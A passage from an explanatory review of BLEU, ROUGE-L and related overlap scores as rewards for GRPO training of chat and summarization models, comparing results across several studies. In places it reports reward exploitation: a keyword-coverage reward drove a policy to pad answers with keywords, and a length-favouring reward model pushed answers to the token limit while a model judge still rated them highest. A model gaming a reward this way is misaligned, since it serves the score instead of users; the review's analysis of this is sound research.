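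BLEU scores for long answers are low even when the answers are good. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every score by ten would leave the advantages unchanged. But if the answers' scores differ only by chance, the division magnifies those differences, and GRPO trains on them as if they reflected quality.

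Chang and colleagues ran GRPO using BLEU, the 8-billion-parameter reward model, or random numbers as the reward. They also fine-tuned models directly on the reference answers. The table shows averages over four benchmarks of chatbot requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model had supervised training on all 50,000 prompts before these runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
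|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one, and it did slightly better than the reward model on Llama. The random reward rules out that GRPO training would have helped regardless of the reward used.

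The supervised fine-tuning results make the result less surprising. GRPO takes 1,250 steps to go through the 5,000 prompts, and fine-tuning on the references for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair, since they work so differently. But on these benchmarks, BLEU seems to have been a way of learning from good references that worked no better than imitating them directly.

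### Which prompts and which references

BLEU's success depended on the choice of prompts. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores and 40.7 after training on random prompts. Training on the prompts with the highest scores gave an average of 33.4, slightly worse than no training. For the Qwen models, a similar choice of prompts mattered less when training with the reward model.

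The source of the references mattered too. With the 1,000 low-scoring prompts, the original Tulu 3 references gave the best result, 45.3. References from OpenAI's o4-mini gave 42.9, from Claude 42.4, from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 41.9, and from DeepSeek-V3 41.2. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 34.6, although it led the Chatbot Arena ranking at the time. Its references averaged 670 tokens, so the policy, which was limited to 512 tokens in training, often could not match their length. References for BLEU therefore need to be a suitable length as well as good answers.

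For each of five models, the researchers measured how well BLEU agreed with users when it used that model's references, and how good the policy trained on those references was. They report a correlation of 0.34 between the two and call it moderately strong, but with only five models it is far from statistically significant.

No run used ROUGE alone as the reward. With five references, training on a combined BLEU and ROUGE-L reward gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 44.2 for either BLEU or BERTScore. One run of each is too little to show that ROUGE-L makes a worse reward.

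### Factual accuracy and a small human check

The policy trained on BLEU also made more accurate statements. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. Its main score combines precision (the share of claims the search results support) with recall, which rises with the number of supported claims up to a set limit.

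| Question set | BLEU: combined | BLEU: precision | Reward model: combined | Reward model: precision | Supervised: combined | Supervised: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, 200 questions | 60.5 | 63.9 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 57.2 |
| LongFact, 100 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| AskHistorians, 100 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 48.4 |

BLEU had the highest precision on all three sets. This fits the population example, since matching a good reference often means reproducing its names and numbers. The reward model isn't given a reference, so it can only assess facts using what it learned in training.

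VeriScore also makes mistakes. Asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three policies named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birth date. VeriScore accepted the BLEU policy's claim that she was the oldest living person. In the same answer, it accepted one statement that she had lived through the Great Depression and rejected another.

For the human check, two of the paper's co-authors compared the answers that the BLEU and reward-model versions of the larger Qwen model gave to 120 prompts, though they had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

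These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in 57 cases and either preferred BLEU's or called a tie in the other 63. If more than six of these were ties, this annotator preferred the reward model more often than BLEU. On the 63 pairs where both annotators had a preference, they agreed only fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The check rules out the kind of collapse that ROUGE rewards caused in 2017, but it is too small to show that the two policies are equally good.

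### Tests by other researchers

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) found a larger gap. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 random prompts, using references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
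| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO, language-model judge with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Supervised, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

BLEU again did far better than random numbers, but it scored 5 to 6 points below the reward model and did worse than supervised training. The random choice of prompts may explain part of this, given what Chang and colleagues found about low-scoring prompts. BLEU was also only a baseline here, so the team may have put less effort into making it work.

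The best reward, which Jiang and colleagues designed themselves, is also partly an overlap score. A language model picks out a reference's important keywords, about 15% of its text, and groups them by the point they support. For each point, the reward is the length of the longest common subsequence of the reference's keywords and the answer's, divided by the length of the longer list. Short programs written by the language model check style, such as length and formatting.

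Dividing by the longer list discourages padding. If a reference has three keywords and an answer goes through all three twice, the answer scores 3/6. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the policy produced extremely long answers that packed in as many keywords as possible, and the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Good references did not prevent this because the scoring rule itself was flawed.

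BLEU also saves less computation than its speed suggests. Chang and colleagues found it up to 48 times as fast as the reward model, but generating the answers takes most of the training time. In the Huawei runs, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with the reward model. BLEU saves more by removing the need to collect human judgments and train a reward model on them.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a study of models that reason before they answer, compares its own models with the ones Chang and colleagues released. On chat and creative writing, Chang and colleagues' models, trained with BLEU as the reward, averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen. The paper's own models, trained with a strong reward model, averaged 24.0 and 30.2. The two teams used different training data as well as different rewards, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

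### ROUGE-L as a reward in 2025

Zongxia Li, Yapei Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained with ROUGE-L as the reward and had people rate the results. (Chang also led the BLEU study.) The references in the 2025 paper were weaker, and included Reddit answers and the output of an older OpenAI model. The team also trained PrefBERT, a small network that, like BLEURT, learned from ratings how to compare an answer with a reference.

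| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | People's rating (1–5) | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 3.37 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 3.49 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 3.98 | 258 |
| Reward model, no reference | 2.55 | 3.99 | 710 |
| Supervised training on the references | 1.93 | 2.59 | 146 |

People rated the reward model's policy well below the one trained on ROUGE-L. The reward model had favoured longer answers, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave this policy the highest rating in the table, which is a reason for caution about every benchmark in this section that relies on a language model as judge. (In the study by Chang and colleagues, length at least did not favour the reward model on Qwen, where its answers were shorter than BLEU's.)

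Training with ROUGE-L as the reward had little effect. The reward rose by only 0.05, and people's ratings barely changed. Training the model to imitate the same weak references directly made it much worse. ROUGE-L did seem to harm a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose rating from GPT-4 fell from 3.21 to 2.62.

The human ratings are rough. Four of the researchers supplied them, and although the paper describes 150 test prompts, most of the models seem, from the published percentages, to have had about 82 rated answers. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 also can't be an average of its ratings on the three datasets, which were all at least 3.5. The reward model's rating is too low to be chance, but the 0.1-point gain from ROUGE-L could be.

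### Changing only the overlap metric

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues at IBM compared several overlap metrics as rewards for a model that answers questions about recorded speech. They trained the same model five times and scored each version on every metric. The overlap metric METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and word stems.

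| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.74 | 56.66 | 40.25 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 53.35 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 53.45 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| ROUGE-2 | 37.82 | 68.59 | 54.15 | 65.27 | 58.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 68.68 | 53.84 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 51.74 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Each metric was highest when it was the reward, but training on a different metric lowered some scores much more than others. Training on BLEU instead of ROUGE-L lowered ROUGE-L by about half a point, while training on ROUGE-L instead of BLEU lowered BLEU by 7 points and METEOR by 9. This may be because the ROUGE rewards led to shorter answers, which BLEU penalizes directly and METEOR penalizes through its emphasis on recall, but the paper doesn't report lengths.

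Elmakies and colleagues recommend BLEU because it gave the best average over all the metrics. But nobody rated the answers, so the experiment shows only that overlap metrics are not interchangeable as rewards. Training also diverged when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, also tested rewards that use a reference, in this case for chest X-ray reports. They turned each sentence of a report into a vector and rewarded the policy for writing sentences close to those in the radiologist's report, in any order. One version of the reward averages the distances between nearest sentences, and the other uses only the worst mismatch. For descriptions of findings, the averaging version did best on one dataset and the worst-mismatch version did best on the other.

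The paper describes its rewards as consistently better than supervised training, but the detailed results include exceptions. For one model's diagnostic conclusions, a score based on which medical conditions a report mentions rose from 0.616 to 0.640 with the worst-mismatch reward, while a score comparing individual clinical details fell from 0.219 to 0.147. The main evaluation relies on automatic metrics, so it doesn't show which change would matter more to a doctor.

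### Why BLEU did better than ROUGE had

Strong references are the most obvious difference from the experiments of 2017 to 2020. ROUGE stopped predicting labelers' choices once OpenAI's summarizer surpassed the reference TL;DRs. Chang and colleagues trained models that were weaker than most of the models that wrote the references, and the trained models still scored below their developers' own chat versions. BLEU would probably stop helping too if a policy caught up with its references.

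The task also affects how well overlap scores work as rewards. Two summaries of the same article usually share a topic and format but differ in emphasis and accuracy, while a base model's answers to a request may differ in whether they follow the request at all. Chatbot answers are also much longer than a 48-token summary, so chance matches and mismatches are more likely to average out.

Stronger starting models help because they already write fluent text. The neural summarizer of Paulus and colleagues, which learned only from news articles and their highlights, produced fragmented text when ROUGE-L was the only reward.

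GRPO's relative comparison probably explains less. Paulus and colleagues also rewarded a summary by how much it outscored another summary of the same article. GRPO compares eight answers instead of two and rescales the differences, which makes training steadier. But a policy can still exploit a bad score, as happened in the keyword experiment.

Chang and colleagues may also have optimized too little to expose BLEU's faults. In the 2020 best-of-N test, selecting by ROUGE improved summaries at first and made them worse only under stronger selection. Chang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts in a single pass, and training on 1,000 had given about the same result. They did not study longer training, and no experiment has varied all these factors separately.

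### Human preferences in the references

BLEU uses no preference data, but the references may reflect such data. Claude and GPT-4o had already been trained on human feedback when they wrote references for the Arena test. A policy that learns to resemble their answers can pick up the helpful tone, formatting and level of detail that people had rewarded in those models. In that case, the policy still benefits from human judgments that another company paid to collect.

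*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In its experiments, fine-tuning on answers by DeepSeek-V3 worked better than training on the preferences of ArmoRM, a strong reward model. References also improved language-model judges. With a reference by GPT-4o and instructions for using it, 11 smaller models agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% without a reference. On a set of summaries written to specific instructions, agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%.

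But besides preferences, a good answer contains correct facts and working solutions, which a weaker model can copy whether or not anyone ever compared two answers. The Tulu 3 references gave the best results with BLEU, and people had written almost half of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need references from an equally capable model without preference training.

In further training, Shi and colleagues had each model judge its own answers with the help of the references. These models beat those that judged without references by 5.3 and 3.6 points on two benchmarks. They also found that judging with references worked better than using BLEU or BERTScore as the training signal. A judge can recognize a correct answer worded differently from the reference, so it makes better use of the same reference.

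### Recent summarizers

Work on summarization itself has mostly moved to other rewards. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) describes a method that rewards agreement among a model's own samples. On XSum, it raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L from 0.361 to 0.419, but a Mistral model's only from 0.230 to 0.243. When the Llama model instead learned from its own judgments of its summaries, its ROUGE-L fell to 0.229. These figures are weak evidence of quality because XSum's references are so unreliable.

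*Text2Grad* (2025) trains a summarizer of Reddit posts on written criticism instead of a single number. It reports a ROUGE-L score 6.7 points higher than a PPO-trained model's, along with results from other metrics and a language-model judge. The ROUGE gain alone doesn't show that readers would prefer the new summaries. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) compares ways of combining several rewards on CNN/DailyMail and on US legislation, and relies mainly on UniEval, a learned metric. The question in 2020 was whether people would prefer a summarizer trained on ROUGE or one trained on a reward model. None of these results answers that question for ROUGE with strong references.

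Length remains a problem for the newer rewards. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for covering the right topics with a separate reward for length. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer to compress an AI agent's history of past work. Another model reconstructs hidden parts of the history from the summary, and a language-model judge scores the precision and recall of each reconstruction. A summary that copied most of the history would score very well, so the reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length.
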